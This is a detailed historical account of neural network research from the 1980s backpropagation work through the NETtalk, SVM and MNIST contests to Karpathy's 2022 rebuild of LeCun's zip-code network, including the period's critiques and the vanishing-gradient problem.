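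In *Geoffrey Hinton on the algorithm powering modern AI*, Patel quotes Hinton as saying that he encouraged Rumelhart to describe the method as gradient descent on an objective function, a single measure of how badly the network is doing. Hinton said this seems obvious now, but people who studied learning rules for the connections between neurons did not usually derive them that way.

The method worked, but it took more than a thousand steps to learn even small problems, and both men worried that it might get stuck in local minima. Rumelhart turned to competitive learning, in which hidden units compete to respond to each input and the winner moves its weights towards that input. The network groups similar patterns without an error signal, but its groupings may not be the ones a task requires.

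Rumelhart also avoided hidden layers on a problem that seemed to need them. He and McClelland wanted a network to learn the past tenses of English verbs, and they found that one layer of adjustable weights was enough if they designed a more elaborate code for the sounds of each word by hand. Rosen's group at SRI had made a similar choice in the 1960s when it put hand-made feature masks in front of Minos.

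In 1983 Hinton and Sejnowski held a meeting in Pittsburgh, and Rumelhart brought slides for two talks, one on backpropagation and one on competitive learning. At the last minute he decided to talk about competitive learning. Unlike Rosenblatt with the perceptron, he had no theorem to offer for backpropagation, and he had no striking result.

### Hinton's objections

Hinton gave Rumelhart two arguments against backpropagation when he heard about it, and an experiment later gave him another reason to drop it.

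Hinton's first objection was symmetry. He took Rosenblatt's proof about identical hidden units to mean that backpropagation could not work, but random starting weights, which remove the problem, were already standard practice.

Then he argued that the method would get stuck in local minima, and that it was hardly worth investigating because nobody could guarantee that it would find the best weights. The objection was reasonable in principle, but it also applied to his own method, the Boltzmann machine, whose learning rule is a form of gradient descent. The machine's random units help it escape poor states while it settles on an answer, but they don't help it escape poor weights.

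Finally, Hinton tested backpropagation for an effect that interested him. If a network learns one thing and then another that disturbs its weights, it should relearn the first much faster than it originally learned it. His backpropagation network did not do this, though a Boltzmann machine later did. He concluded that backpropagation was not very interesting, which he afterwards called one of the "crazy inferences that people make". A chapter he wrote with Sejnowski for the PDP volumes lists rapid relearning after damage among the Boltzmann machine's main attractions, which confirms that the effect mattered to him. But the test showed only that backpropagation lacked this property in one experiment, not whether it could train hidden units.

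In 2024 Hinton told Galanos that the belief that networks get stuck in local optima was a myth, and that it had survived for years in symbolic AI because nobody checked. He says in *Talking Nets* that he had believed it too. Slow computers are a poor excuse for not checking, since training a network on a problem as small as exclusive-or was enough to begin testing the belief.

### The weekend program

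Sejnowski was quicker to try backpropagation. When Rumelhart showed it to him, apparently in 1983, he ran it alongside the Boltzmann machine and found it about ten times faster and, if he let it run longer, more accurate. His account is more credible than most because he had helped invent the Boltzmann machine and still thought it the more elegant method.

Oddly, this did not persuade Hinton, who saw him every month. The date may be slightly wrong, or Hinton may have cared less about speed than about the brain. A brain's billions of neurons could take samples at the same time, so a rule that ran slowly on a computer might still be the right theory of the brain.

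Hinton spent more than a year trying to improve the Boltzmann machine before he gave up on it. Its performance would rise and then get worse with further training, which he and his colleagues called "going sour". He produced a three-inch stack of printouts before he understood why. As the weights grew, so did the energy barriers between states. At a temperature of 1, a state at the top of a barrier of 5 is about 150 times less likely than the state at the bottom. If the weights double, the barrier becomes 10 and the state at the top is about 22,000 times less likely. The network got trapped in local minima and could no longer reach equilibrium, so the learning rule was using false measurements. Hinton reduced the problem by continually shrinking the weights slightly, but the machine still did not work well enough.

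Hinton said he went back to backpropagation "in a moment of desperation" and asked his research group for a volunteer to program it. None of the ten or so students would. They objected that neurons send bits, not real numbers, and that units had to be random and binary. Hinton had taught them these arguments himself. According to Werbos, Minsky had raised a similar objection a dozen years earlier.

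Hinton wrote the program himself in LISP over a weekend. He tested it on the 8-3-8 encoder, which has eight inputs, three hidden units and eight outputs. One input comes on at a time, and the network must turn on the matching output, so the three hidden units have to distinguish eight cases. In a Boltzmann machine, whose units are either on or off, three hidden units have exactly eight patterns, from 000 to 111. A perfect solution has to use all of them, so each hidden unit must come on for exactly four of the eight inputs. Hinton looked for this structure in the weights and did not find it.

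"I thought, 'Oh well, it turns out backpropagation's not that good after all,'" he recalled. Then he checked the error and found that it was zero. Sigmoid units can take any value between 0 and 1, so the eight inputs correspond to eight points inside a cube. Each output unit only has to separate its own point from the other seven with a plane. The corners of the cube allow this, but so do any eight points on a sphere inside it, and the network had found a working arrangement other than the one he was looking for.

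### From the experiments to print

Rumelhart had also returned to the method in about 1984, because he felt that the group could not keep avoiding networks that learned their own hidden units. He said that he and Hinton wrote the paper in the spring of 1985 and did "a whole bunch of experiments in order to have something to say". Rumelhart and colleagues' report is dated September 1985, which fits his account well. He thought the *Nature* version followed that autumn, and it appeared in 1986. It cites LeCun's 1985 paper, so the group knew of at least one rival by then, but there is no sign that competition hurried them.

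Hinton's accounts of the PDP volumes don't quite agree. In *Talking Nets* he said that the editors were finishing the books when the group decided to add a chapter on backpropagation. He told Mitchell that he dropped out as one of the books' main authors at the last minute, because he thought backpropagation was a silly idea and saw no point in putting his name on books that were mainly about it. But backpropagation can hardly have been the main subject if the chapter on it was a late addition. He may have left the project earlier than he remembered, while he still had faith in Boltzmann machines, and the chapter's later fame may have influenced his account. The title pages support his claim that he left, since they name Rumelhart, McClelland and the PDP Research Group.

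## How were neural networks received after 1986?

The PDP volumes sold far better than two thick books of cognitive science normally do. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of symbolic AI, and his brother Stuart, who had derived a forerunner of backpropagation in 1962, reported in 1988 that 6,000 orders were waiting on the day the books went on sale and that more than 45,000 sets were in print. Conferences grew quickly too:

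| Meeting | Date | People attending |
|---|---|---|
| Santa Barbara, California | 1985 | 60 |
| Snowbird, Utah | April 1986 | 160 |
| San Diego, California | June 1987 | 1,500 to 2,000 |
| Denver, Colorado | November 1987 | 750 |
| San Diego, California | July 1988 | 2,200 |

The Snowbird organisers had to turn applicants away months before the PDP volumes and the *Nature* article came out, so the start of the boom probably owed more to Hopfield and the physicists who followed him than to backpropagation.

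Widrow went to the Snowbird meeting after two decades of work on adaptive filters. When a speaker mentioned something he had done in 1963, Widrow raised his hand and introduced himself, because nobody in the room knew what he looked like. He remembered the meeting as a family reunion with people he had never met, and decided to go back to neural networks.

Grossberg, Kohonen and Amari, who had all worked on neural networks through the 1970s, led the founding of the International Neural Network Society in 1987. It had 1,200 members by the end of that year and 3,500 by 1989. Twenty-five companies showed products at the 1987 San Diego conference, and by the end of 1990 there were about 300 vendors worldwide. Michel Rappa and Koenraad Debackere of MIT estimated from published papers that the research community grew from about 200 people to 1,200 between 1986 and 1988.

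### DARPA's study

ARPA, renamed DARPA in 1972, also took an interest. In the summer of 1987 Jasper Lupo, who managed its work on automatic target recognition, asked for short papers on possible neural network projects and received almost 300. He then commissioned a national study, which MIT's Lincoln Laboratory ran from October 1987 to February 1988 with Widrow as director. The panels heard some 250 presentations, including one by Minsky. The physicist Richard Feynman, who also spoke to them, asked what neural networks were good for, how anyone knew that, and how well other techniques did the same job.

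MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *DARPA Neural Network Study* (1989) describes 77 applications, of which four were in regular use: a system that judged the risk of loans, a monitor for a light-bulb production line, a speech recogniser with a vocabulary of 100 words, and the adaptive equaliser in telephone networks. The equaliser was the most successful of the four. It was a single linear unit that usually learned by Widrow's LMS rule of 1960, and one of the study's panels did not count it as a neural network.

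The study also compared the simulators of the time, which could process about ten million connections a second, with a fly's nervous system, which manages about a billion. MIT Lincoln Laboratory warned that without better hardware the field would "once again drift off into the wilderness". One panel recommended that DARPA first fund basic research and work on general problems such as speech and early vision, rather than one large, highly visible system. It also wanted shared test problems and reviews of both failed and successful projects.

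The study led to a proposal for an eight-year, $390 million programme, although Widrow had wanted five times as much. The Scientist's *Neural Nets Are Sparking Heated Debates Among Their Enthusiasts* put the cost at more than $400 million. Lupo told the 1988 San Diego conference that he believed the technology was "more important than the atom bomb".

DARPA approved $33 million, but accounts differ on how long the money was meant to last. *The Nation* (Los Angeles Times, 1988) reported 17 months, *Funding Briefs* (The Scientist) described a two-year programme of seed grants, and a later report gave 28 months. DARPA was spending at roughly 30 to 50 per cent of the proposed rate. Craig Fields, its deputy director of research, admitted that the programme was a gamble. He said people believed that large networks would do well on large problems, but the theory was "not good enough to support that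 statement".

Even this was a big change for an agency that had long supported symbolic AI. According to the study, DARPA had largely abandoned neural networks after Minsky and Papert's criticism. But the study dated the field's "wilderness years" from 1960, nine years before their book.

### NETtalk

The best-known demonstration of the period was NETtalk, which learned to read English aloud. Sejnowski and Rosenberg chose the task because English spelling mixes rules with exceptions (*Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, 1987). Most words ending in "ave", such as "gave" and "brave", have a long vowel, but "have" does not.

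The network took seven letters at a time as input and predicted the sound of the middle one, using the other six as context. Each position had 29 input units, one for each letter of the alphabet and three for punctuation and word boundaries. These 203 input units fed 80 hidden units, which fed 26 output units. Twenty-one of the output units described how a speaker makes the sound, for instance whether the vocal cords vibrate, and the other five marked stress and syllable boundaries. The network had 18,629 weights in total, one for each of its 18,320 connections and a threshold weight for each of its 309 units.

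Sejnowski and Rosenberg trained NETtalk by backpropagation on 1,024 words of a first-grader's informal speech. At first the network distinguished only vowels from consonants, and its output sounded like babbling. It then learned the boundaries between words, and after ten passes through the text listeners could understand it. After 50 passes it gave the right sound for 95 per cent of the letters. It was right for 78 per cent of the letters in the child's next 439 words, which it had not been trained on.

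Those figures are for single sounds, although MIT Lincoln Laboratory mistakenly reported a similar result as a percentage of words pronounced correctly. If errors fell at random, a network that got 78 per cent of sounds right would pronounce a five-sound word perfectly only 29 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent, it would do so 77 per cent of the time.

NETtalk's hidden units contributed less to its performance than the publicity suggested. On the 1,000 most common English words, a version with no hidden units was 82 per cent accurate, and adding 120 hidden units raised this to 98 per cent. A single-layer network of the kind Rosenblatt and Widrow could train would therefore have worked as a crude NETtalk.

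Accounts usually give NETtalk's training time as about 12 hours on a VAX minicomputer. This is hard to reconcile with Sejnowski and Rosenberg's own figures. Their program processed about two letters a second in a network of 10,000 weights, so 50 passes through the training text with NETtalk's 18,629 weights would have taken roughly two days. Twelve hours would have covered about ten passes, the point at which the speech first became understandable.

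They also damaged the trained network by adding random amounts to its weights. Small changes made little difference, and after larger ones the network relearned the task much faster than it had first learned it. Hinton had lost interest in backpropagation partly because his own test failed to show rapid relearning. He had disturbed the weights differently, by teaching the network something else, but the NETtalk result suggests that he gave up on the method too soon.

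People compared NETtalk with DECtalk, a commercial speech synthesiser that looked up common and irregular words in a table and applied rules to the others. DECtalk was better, but its development had taken about 15 years, and Sejnowski and Rosenberg had done their experiments in a summer. Dennis Klatt, whose research led to DECtalk, objected that the comparison was unfair. Most of the 15 years had gone into producing a good voice, and the rules for turning letters into sounds had taken about three. NETtalk did only the letter-to-sound conversion and used DECtalk's speech generator for the voice, so part of what listeners admired was Klatt's work.

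Klatt's objection is convincing, but a summer is still much less than three years. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's study concluded that a proper comparison was impossible because nobody knew how long a network would need to match DECtalk's accuracy, or how good DECtalk's rules had been after one summer. Klatt also thought NETtalk's seven-letter window was too narrow for it ever to compete. Sejnowski later widened the window to 11 letters and trained the network on 18,000 words, and it then got 92 per cent of the sounds right in 2,000 new words. The study still predicted that neural networks were "not likely to contribute anything" to speech synthesis without a fundamentally new approach. Commercial systems now use neural networks both to interpret the text and to generate the voice, though these networks are vastly larger than NETtalk and are designed very differently.

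### Engineers, psychologists and AI researchers

Most of the newcomers came from outside AI. When Rappa and Debackere surveyed about 700 neural network researchers in 1990, 34 per cent had a background in electrical engineering, 19 per cent in the physical sciences and 18 per cent in computer science. Only 5 per cent came from psychology and cognitive science.

Engineers mostly wanted a classifier they could train without first working out the statistics of their data. For example, Paul Gorman and Sejnowski trained a network with 60 inputs to tell the sonar echo of a metal cylinder from that of a rock. After training on 104 echoes, it classified 90 per cent of another 104 correctly, about as well as human operators. The network did not have to resemble a brain or explain thought, so most of the arguments of the late 1980s did not affect this kind of work.

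There were fewer psychologists, but they had more at stake. George Miller, one of the founders of cognitive psychology, called the new approach the most important revolution in psychology in his lifetime. Papert thought it was welcomed because it brought back behaviourism, which explained behaviour by stimuli, responses and rewards, and made it respectable by adding something that looked like neurons. His comparison fits the way the networks were trained from outside, but it misses what interested the PDP group most. Behaviourists refused to discuss internal representations, while Rumelhart and his colleagues published detailed studies of what their hidden units had learned.

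Resistance was strongest among people with an investment in AI. Tomaso Poggio, an MIT vision researcher who served on one of the DARPA panels, joked that brain scientists caught a new epidemic every 20 years, and that connectionism had followed Gestalt psychology, cybernetics and perceptrons. He thought there was a good chance connectionism would end the way perceptrons had. Minsky opened his talk at the 1988 San Diego conference with "Everybody seems to think I'm the devil". Most of the talk repeated the criticisms he and Papert had just published, though some listeners took it as an apology.

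### Does hill-climbing fail on large problems?

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams had claimed that backpropagation "leads to solutions in virtually every case" and that this answered the challenge in *Perceptrons*. Minsky and Papert replied in the book's expanded 1988 edition that backpropagation was only an efficient way to compute a slope, so it had all the old weaknesses of hill-climbing. They wrote that everybody in the early days of cybernetics had known that hill-climbing worked on easy problems but almost always became impractical on larger ones. Nobody had proved anything about which problems backpropagation could solve dependably. Without a theory, they said, nobody could tell whether the 45,200 presentations that the parity network had needed were a good result or a bad one.

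The evidence available in 1988 could not settle the argument, because nearly all the networks were small. The results on parity supported Minsky and Papert. Gerald Tesauro and Bob Janssens measured the training time that year for between two and eight inputs and found that it roughly quadrupled with each extra input. If that pattern continued, 20 inputs would take about four billion times as long as four. NETtalk was evidence against them, since it had 745 times as many weights as the parity network and learned a useful task, pronunciation, in days. Whether a typical problem was more like parity or pronunciation was a matter of judgement, and Minsky told an interviewer that nobody yet knew whether the new networks solved any difficult problems.

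The prediction that hill-climbing would become impractical on large problems was wrong for most of the tasks people care about. Gradient descent, a form of hill-climbing, now trains language models with hundreds of billions of weights. In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and by 2026 such models had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

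Minsky and Papert's complaint about theory has held up better. There is still no theorem for predicting which tasks a given network will learn, and parity is still hard for a network that must answer in one step. Language models usually get around this by working through the digits one at a time or by writing a short program, both of which break the problem into easy pieces.

They also wrote that multilayer networks would be no better than perceptrons at recognising whether a figure is connected. This is not true of layered networks in general, since each layer can carry out one step of the marking procedure that a serial computer uses. In such a network, each grid point has one threshold unit per layer. The unit receives an input of 5 if its own point is black, plus 1 for each mark in the previous layer on that point or its four neighbours. With a threshold of 5.5, it fires only if the point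 is black and at least one of those five points is already marked. Starting from one marked black point, the marks spread by one step per layer, and a final layer checks whether any black point remains unmarked.

But a spiral on a 20 by 20 grid can be about 200 points long, so this design would need about 200 layers. Networks in 1988 usually had one hidden layer, and Minsky and Papert's scepticism was reasonable for such networks when their detectors were small.

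### Can a network think systematically?

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn raised a deeper objection in 1988. People's thoughts come in related families. Anyone who can think that Mary loves Paul can also think that Paul loves Mary. Symbolic theories explain this easily, because both thoughts combine the same three symbols by the same rule. A network, they argued, has only units that influence one another through weights, so nothing prevents it from representing one thought and not the other. They added that a network that did handle both would only implement a symbolic system, and psychologists could ignore it much as they ignore the wiring of a computer.

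The difficulty is real for the simplest kind of network. If the pattern for a sentence is just the sum of the patterns for its words, the two sentences have exactly the same pattern. Paul Smolensky, a member of the PDP group, proposed a way round this. Let m and p be the patterns for Mary and Paul, and let a and b be patterns for the roles of lover and loved. The thought that Mary loves Paul is then a grid of units with the activities

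uᵢⱼ = mᵢaⱼ + pᵢbⱼ

and the reverse thought swaps m and p. To find out who does the loving, multiply each uᵢⱼ by aⱼ and add up over j. If a has length 1 and does not overlap with b, the answer is exactly m for the first thought and p for the second. This is the arithmetic of the associative memories of 1972, with activities in place of weights. The same reading-out procedure works for any pair of people, including pairs the network has never met.

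Fodor and Brian McLaughlin answered in 1990 that Smolensky had shown only that a network can be systematic, not why every human mind must be. Symbolic systems do not obviously meet this demanding standard either, since a programmer can easily write a symbolic program that accepts one sentence and rejects its reverse.

At the time, neither side had a network that could handle more than a small fragment of language. Later experiments gave each side some support. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni taught networks to turn commands such as "walk twice" into actions. Networks that had learned "jump" only by itself failed almost completely on "jump twice". In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but could name the celebrity when given the parent only 33 per cent of the time.

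Today's language models, however, handle Mary and Paul correctly in either order when the sentence is in their input, and they can follow long arguments that depend on who did what to whom. Fodor and Pylyshyn seem to have been right that the architecture does not guarantee systematic thought, but they seem to have been wrong to conclude that a network could not learn it from examples. These models are also hard to dismiss as mere implementations of a symbolic theory, since nobody had such a theory for them to implement.

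### The past tense

Steven Pinker, a psychologist, and Alan Prince, a linguist, attacked Rumelhart and McClelland's neural network model of how children learn the English past tense. Children often say "came" correctly, then start saying "comed", and later return to "came". Linguists usually explained "comed" by saying that the child had discovered a rule, "add -ed", and was applying it too widely. The network made the same mistakes in the same order without containing any rule, and the PDP volumes presented this as a major success.

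The network coded each word as overlapping groups of three sounds, so "came" was *start-k-a*, *k-a-m* and *a-m-end*. One layer of adjustable weights connected the code for the present tense to the code for the past. Rumelhart and McClelland first trained it on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular, and then added 410 more, of which 334 were regular.

Pinker and Prince's best argument, published in 1988, was that this training schedule produced the dip in the network's performance on irregular verbs. The network suddenly met many more verbs with past tenses in "-ed", which temporarily overwhelmed the irregular ones. Children don't experience such a sudden increase, because the share of regular verbs in their parents' speech stays fairly steady. Pinker and Prince also found that the network failed on about a third of new regular verbs. For "mail" it produced "membled", where a child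 who knew the rule would have said "mailed".

These criticisms badly undermined the model but applied much less to networks in general, because the model had no hidden units and relied on a poor hand-made code for sounds. Other researchers soon built networks with hidden units that avoided some of its faults. In 2018 Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell showed that a modern network learned nearly all its training verbs and gave sensible past tenses for most new regular ones. A year later, Maria Corkery and colleagues found that such networks gave different answers on invented verbs depending on their random starting weights, and did not match people's preferences especially well.

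The underlying dispute was whether people, or machines, use rules at all. In 2025 Valentin Hofmann and colleagues tested how a language model turned invented adjectives into nouns, choosing between endings such as "-ness" and "-ity". Where English is consistent, a rule explained the model's choices as well as any other explanation did. Where English varies, comparison with similar words in the training data explained them much better. This supports Rumelhart and McClelland's view that a network can behave as if it had a rule without storing one, though it does not settle how children do it.

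### Is backpropagation possible in a brain?

Grossberg objected in 1987 that backpropagation could not be a model of the brain. Backpropagation uses the strength of a hidden unit's forward connection to carry the error back to that unit. A synapse normally passes signals one way, so the brain would need a separate return path with a copy of every forward weight. Each copy would have to change whenever the original did, and nobody knew of a mechanism that could transfer weights from one set of synapses to another.

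Francis Crick, who had shared the Nobel Prize for discovering the structure of DNA and had since turned to the brain, made similar points in *Nature* in 1989. He was not hostile to the movement and had co-written a chapter on the anatomy of the cortex for the PDP volumes. But he complained that many models used units that excited some neighbours and inhibited others, which real neurons in the cortex rarely do, and that there was no sign in the brain of the precise backward signals that backpropagation would require.

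Rumelhart and his colleagues answered that they had never claimed the brain uses backpropagation. This protected the method but made the whole approach less appealing to psychologists, who had liked it partly because it seemed more like the brain than symbolic programs did.

Grossberg's objection later proved less serious than it looked. In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues sent the errors back through fixed random weights instead of copies of the forward weights. The network still learned, because the forward weights gradually adjusted until the random signals became useful. Two years later, a team that included Lillicrap found that this and similar methods did much worse than backpropagation on large collections of photographs. Exact copies may therefore not be necessary for learning, but they seem to help a great deal on harder tasks.

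Neuroscientists still disagree about whether the cortex does anything similar to backpropagation. Hinton suggested in 2023 that backpropagation might be a better learning method than the one the brain uses.

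## Why did neural networks lose ground again in the 1990s?

By 2000 backpropagation was in the textbooks, but it worked badly in networks with many layers. It trained shallow networks well, though support vector machines were about as accurate and easier to use. That year the organisers of the Neural Information Processing Systems conference (NIPS) found that papers with "neural networks" in the title had a lower chance of acceptance. Papers whose titles mentioned support vector machines had a higher one, as Simard, Steinkraus and Platt (2003) recalled in *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis*.

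### The vanishing gradient

Backpropagation passes an error signal back one layer by multiplying it by the weight it travels along and by the slope of the receiving unit's sigmoid. Take the simplest deep network, a chain with one unit in each layer. If the output unit's error signal is δ, the signal n layers back is

δ × w₁σ′₁ × w₂σ′₂ × … × wₙσ′ₙ

where w₁ is the last weight in the chain, σ′₁ is the slope of the unit just before it, and so on. Since a sigmoid's slope is never more than ¼, a chain in which every weight is 1 keeps at most (¼)¹⁰ of the signal after ten layers, which is about one millionth. That is the best case, with every unit's output at 0.5. If the outputs are 0.88, the slope is 0.105 and less than a billionth is left.

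The weights near the input then hardly move. The last layers learn to use whatever features the random starting weights produce, which is roughly what the Mark I did. A higher learning rate doesn't help, because it speeds up every layer by the same factor. A rate that moved the first layer at a useful speed would move the last layer about a million times too far.

Larger weights do not reliably prevent vanishing gradients. A weight above 4 could make up for a slope of ¼, but a larger weight also pushes the unit's sum away from zero, where the slope is much smaller. In a long chain of sigmoid units without thresholds, all with the same positive weight, each layer multiplies the gradient by at most about 0.28, which happens when the weight is about 1.6. With a weight of 8, the outputs are so close to 1 that the factor is about 0.003. Thresholds can bring the sums back to zero, but then a weight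 of 8 doubles the gradient at every layer. Over ten layers it grows about a thousandfold, a problem known as the exploding gradient.

Sepp Hochreiter, a student at the Technical University of Munich, analysed the problem in a 1991 diploma thesis written in German, and later gave the derivation in English in *The Vanishing Gradient Problem During Learning Recurrent Neural Nets and Problem Solutions*. He studied recurrent networks, which feed their own outputs back in as inputs to process a sequence. Running such a network for 100 steps is like running a network of 100 layers that all share the same weights. In one test, the network had to remember the first symbol of a sequence to predict the last. A standard gradient method succeeded in up to 78 per cent of trials when the gap was four steps, but never when it was ten, even after five million sequences.

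Yoshua Bengio, Patrice Simard and Paolo Frasconi reached a similar result in 1994 and found a trade-off behind it. A network that stores something reliably must damp small disturbances, or noise would gradually corrupt the memory. But the gradient measures how much a small change now affects the result later, so damping disturbances also shrinks the gradient the network learns from. If each step shrinks a disturbance to 80 per cent of its size, about one part in 70,000 remains after 50 steps. In 2013, Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio called vanishing and exploding gradients "widely known issues" in *On the difficulty of training recurrent neural networks*, citing the 1994 paper for the details.

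In 1997, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published long short-term memory (LSTM), a remedy for recurrent networks. Its memory units add new information to their old value instead of passing that value through a weight and a sigmoid at every step. The factor per step is therefore exactly 1, and the product over a thousand steps is still 1. Other units act as gates that keep out irrelevant inputs. On a version of the same task with a gap of 100 steps, LSTM succeeded in every trial after about 5,000 sequences, while ordinary backpropagation never did.

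The vanishing gradient probably did less to drive researchers away than to keep those who stayed from building deeper networks. A typical network of the time had one or two hidden layers, where the gradient shrinks by a factor of 4 or 16, which is only a nuisance. Mathematicians had also proved around 1989 that a single hidden layer, if large enough, can approximate any continuous function, so few people saw a strong reason to add more. As a result, the neural networks competing with other methods were shallow.

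### Support vector machines

The rival, the support-vector network, was close to what Rosenblatt had built, with a fixed first stage followed by a single layer of adjustable weights. *Support-Vector Networks* (Cortes and Vapnik, 1995) presented it as a successor to the perceptron. Vladimir Vapnik had worked out the core of the method in the Soviet Union in the 1960s, and he and Corinna Cortes completed it at Bell Laboratories.

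If two classes are linearly separable, many different lines or planes will divide them, and the perceptron rule stops at the first one it finds. A support vector machine (SVM) picks the one with the widest empty strip on either side. With targets y of +1 and −1, the problem is to

minimise w·w, subject to y(w·x + b) ≥ 1 for every example

where w is the list of weights, x is the input and b is the threshold weight. The strip is 2/√(w·w) wide, so the smallest weights give the widest strip. This is another bowl-shaped problem with one lowest point, and there are no local minima to worry about. Only the examples at the edge of the strip, the support vectors, affect the answer. The others could be deleted without changing it.

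Real data are seldom linearly separable, so the SVM first expands each input into a much longer list of features, such as all the products of up to four pixels. A 16 by 16 image has about a billion of these. In 1992 Bernhard Boser, Isabelle Guyon and Vapnik found that a program never has to compute this list. It needs only the overlap between the lists of two images, u and v. For products of up to d pixels, with the features suitably scaled, that overlap equals (u·v + 1)ᵈ.

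Exclusive-or is a small example. If the inputs are coded as +1 and −1, the target is +1 when they differ, and d = 2, then the overlap is 9 between a pattern and itself and 1 between any two different patterns. The solution gives each of the four examples a weight of ⅛, with the sign of its target. The weighted sum of overlaps is (9 + 1 − 1 − 1)/8 = 1 for a pattern whose target is +1 and −1 for the others, so all four answers are right without training any hidden units.

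Cortes and Vapnik added the soft margin, which lets the machine misclassify a few training examples with a penalty, C, that the user sets. This made the method usable on messy data.

An SVM whose features are products of up to four black-or-white pixels is a perceptron of order 4 in Minsky and Papert's sense, so it can't compute the parity of more than four points. This hardly mattered to people sorting letters or diagnosing faults, who cared more about convenience. Someone training a network had to choose the number of layers and units, the learning rate, the starting weights and when to stop, while someone training an SVM chose a type of feature and a value for C. The type of feature made little difference on postal digits, where the error stayed between 4.2 and 4.7 per cent as the limit on pixels per product rose from two to seven.

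SVMs also came with a theory. Minsky and Papert had complained in 1988 that backpropagation lacked one. If the training data are separable, an SVM's expected error on new examples is at most the expected number of support vectors divided by the number of training examples. The number of features doesn't appear in the bound, so even a billion features need not make the error large. On the postal digits, the bound was 3 per cent or less for each of the ten yes-or-no classifiers, and the actual error was at most 1.5 per cent. Nobody could give a comparable figure for a neural network before testing it.

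### The contest on handwritten digits

Neural networks were strong competitors from the start. LeCun had moved to Bell Laboratories after working with Hinton in Toronto, and in 1989 his group trained a network to read handwritten zip codes from US mail. Backpropagation set all of the network's weights. In earlier networks, engineers had tuned some of the weights by hand, according to Chameleon's *Reproducing "Deep Neural Nets"* (2023), a set of teaching notebooks.

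LeCun, Boser and colleagues (1989), in *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition*, built knowledge of the task into their network's wiring. Each unit in the first hidden layer received input from only a 5 by 5 patch of the image. The layer had 12 groups of 64 units, and all the units in a group shared the same 25 weights, so each group detected one feature anywhere in the image. The 768 units had 19,968 connections but only 1,068 adjustable numbers, including a threshold for every unit. This design, called a convolutional network, did the job of the photographic masks in SRI's Minos, but the network learned its own masks.

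In 1995 the same laboratory compared its networks with SVMs and other methods on MNIST, a new set of 60,000 training digits and 10,000 test digits. LeCun, Jackel and colleagues, in *Learning Algorithms for Classification*, had Cortes and Vapnik among their co-authors, so both sides had a say in the comparison. They gave these figures for a Sun workstation of the time:

| Method | Test error | Training time | Time to read one digit | Memory |
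|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-layer network | 8.4% | half a day | 0.001 s | 0.016 MB |
| Three nearest training images | 2.4% | none | 1 s | 12 MB |
| Network with one hidden layer | 1.6% | 7 days | 0.1 s | 0.49 MB |
| SVM | 1.1% | 10 days | 2 s | 11 MB |
| LeNet 4, a convolutional network | 1.1% | 14 days | 0.03 s | 0.068 MB |
| LeNet 5, a larger one | 0.9% | 20 days | 0.04 s | 0.24 MB |

A combination of three copies of LeNet 4 had the lowest error rate, 0.7 per cent. The differences between the top methods are small, given that the error rates are uncertain by about 0.1 percentage points. The SVM was slow because it had to compare each new digit with about 25,000 stored ones. LeCun and colleagues predicted that the networks' advantage in speed and memory would grow with the size of the training set.

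SVMs did better on the older postal digits. Cortes and Vapnik reported error rates of 4.2 per cent for their best SVM, 5.1 per cent for LeNet 1, 6.6 per cent for the best network with one hidden layer and 2.5 per cent for people. But the SVM benefited from images that a program had first straightened and smoothed, and its lead over LeNet 1 was about 18 digits out of 2,000.

So neural networks did not lose on accuracy, at least on this task. But the convolutional networks owed their success to years of work by specialists on one kind of problem, while the SVM used no knowledge of images. LeCun and colleagues pointed out that it would do just as well if someone scrambled the pixels of every image in the same way. An engineer with a month to solve an unfamiliar problem therefore had good reason to choose the SVM.

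The comparison also contained a result that should have troubled the sceptics. The network with one hidden layer had an error of only 1.6 per cent, although it had 123,300 weights and just 60,000 training examples. By the usual rule of thumb, it should have memorised the examples and done badly on new digits. LeCun and colleagues called this "somewhat of a mystery". They guessed that training starts with small weights, which make a network behave like a much simpler one, and lets the complexity grow only as needed. The usual advice to keep networks small was therefore wrong in at least one well-documented case, but nobody could explain why.

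### Rejected papers

Bengio said he had to pressure his students to work on neural networks in the late 1990s and early 2000s because they feared rejection. Rejections were quite common, and Deep Dojo quotes him giving a typical reason: "Oh. We don't do neural nets anymore." Hinton remembered sceptics who were sure neural networks would never understand natural language. Bengio told BarrieToday that opinion took about two decades to shift.

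These are the memories of people who turned out to be right, so they may be slightly exaggerated. The NIPS organisers' finding is better evidence because it comes from the people running the conference, but it doesn't prove prejudice. If the most ambitious researchers had moved to SVMs, the remaining papers on neural networks may have been weaker on average. A result from 2003 suggests that fashion did play a part. Simard and colleagues reported an error of 0.4 per cent on MNIST with a simple convolutional network, against 0.6 per cent for the best SVM, but this did little to revive interest. They blamed neural networks' reputation for needing "arcane black magic" to train, though their own network did without most of the usual tricks.

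The loss of funding is much harder to document than the rejections. No American agency is known to have cancelled a large neural network programme in the 1990s because of SVMs, and researchers' recollections are mostly about reviewers and students. Some funding was lost for reasons unrelated to opinions about neural networks. AT&T's 1995 decision to split into three companies broke up the team that had turned LeCun's networks into a commercial cheque reader. The Canadian research organisation CIFAR kept supporting the field. It had helped bring Hinton to Canada in 1987 with a fellowship, and in 2004 it started a programme that brought him together with Bengio and LeCun.

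### A network of 1989 with the methods of 2022

In 2022 Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, rebuilt the 1989 zip-code network to see how much the field had progressed in 33 years. The original had 9,760 weights and learned from 7,291 images. Its 23 training passes took three days on a Sun workstation, and it misread 5 per cent of 2,007 test digits. The original images were apparently lost, so Karpathy shrank MNIST digits to the same size and drew the same number of them at random. His copy misread 4.09 per cent and trained in about 90 seconds on a laptop, roughly 3,000 times faster.

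He then kept the size of the network fixed and changed everything else, one step at a time.

| Version | Passes | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the 1989 network | 23 | 4.09% |
| Modern error measure (cross-entropy) | 23 | 4.38% |
| Also a modern rule for the size of each step (AdamW) | 23 | 3.59% |
| Also images shifted at random by up to one pixel | 60 | 2.19% |
| Also dropout and rectified units | 80 | 1.59% |
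| 1989 methods, 50,000 training images | 100 | 2.74% |
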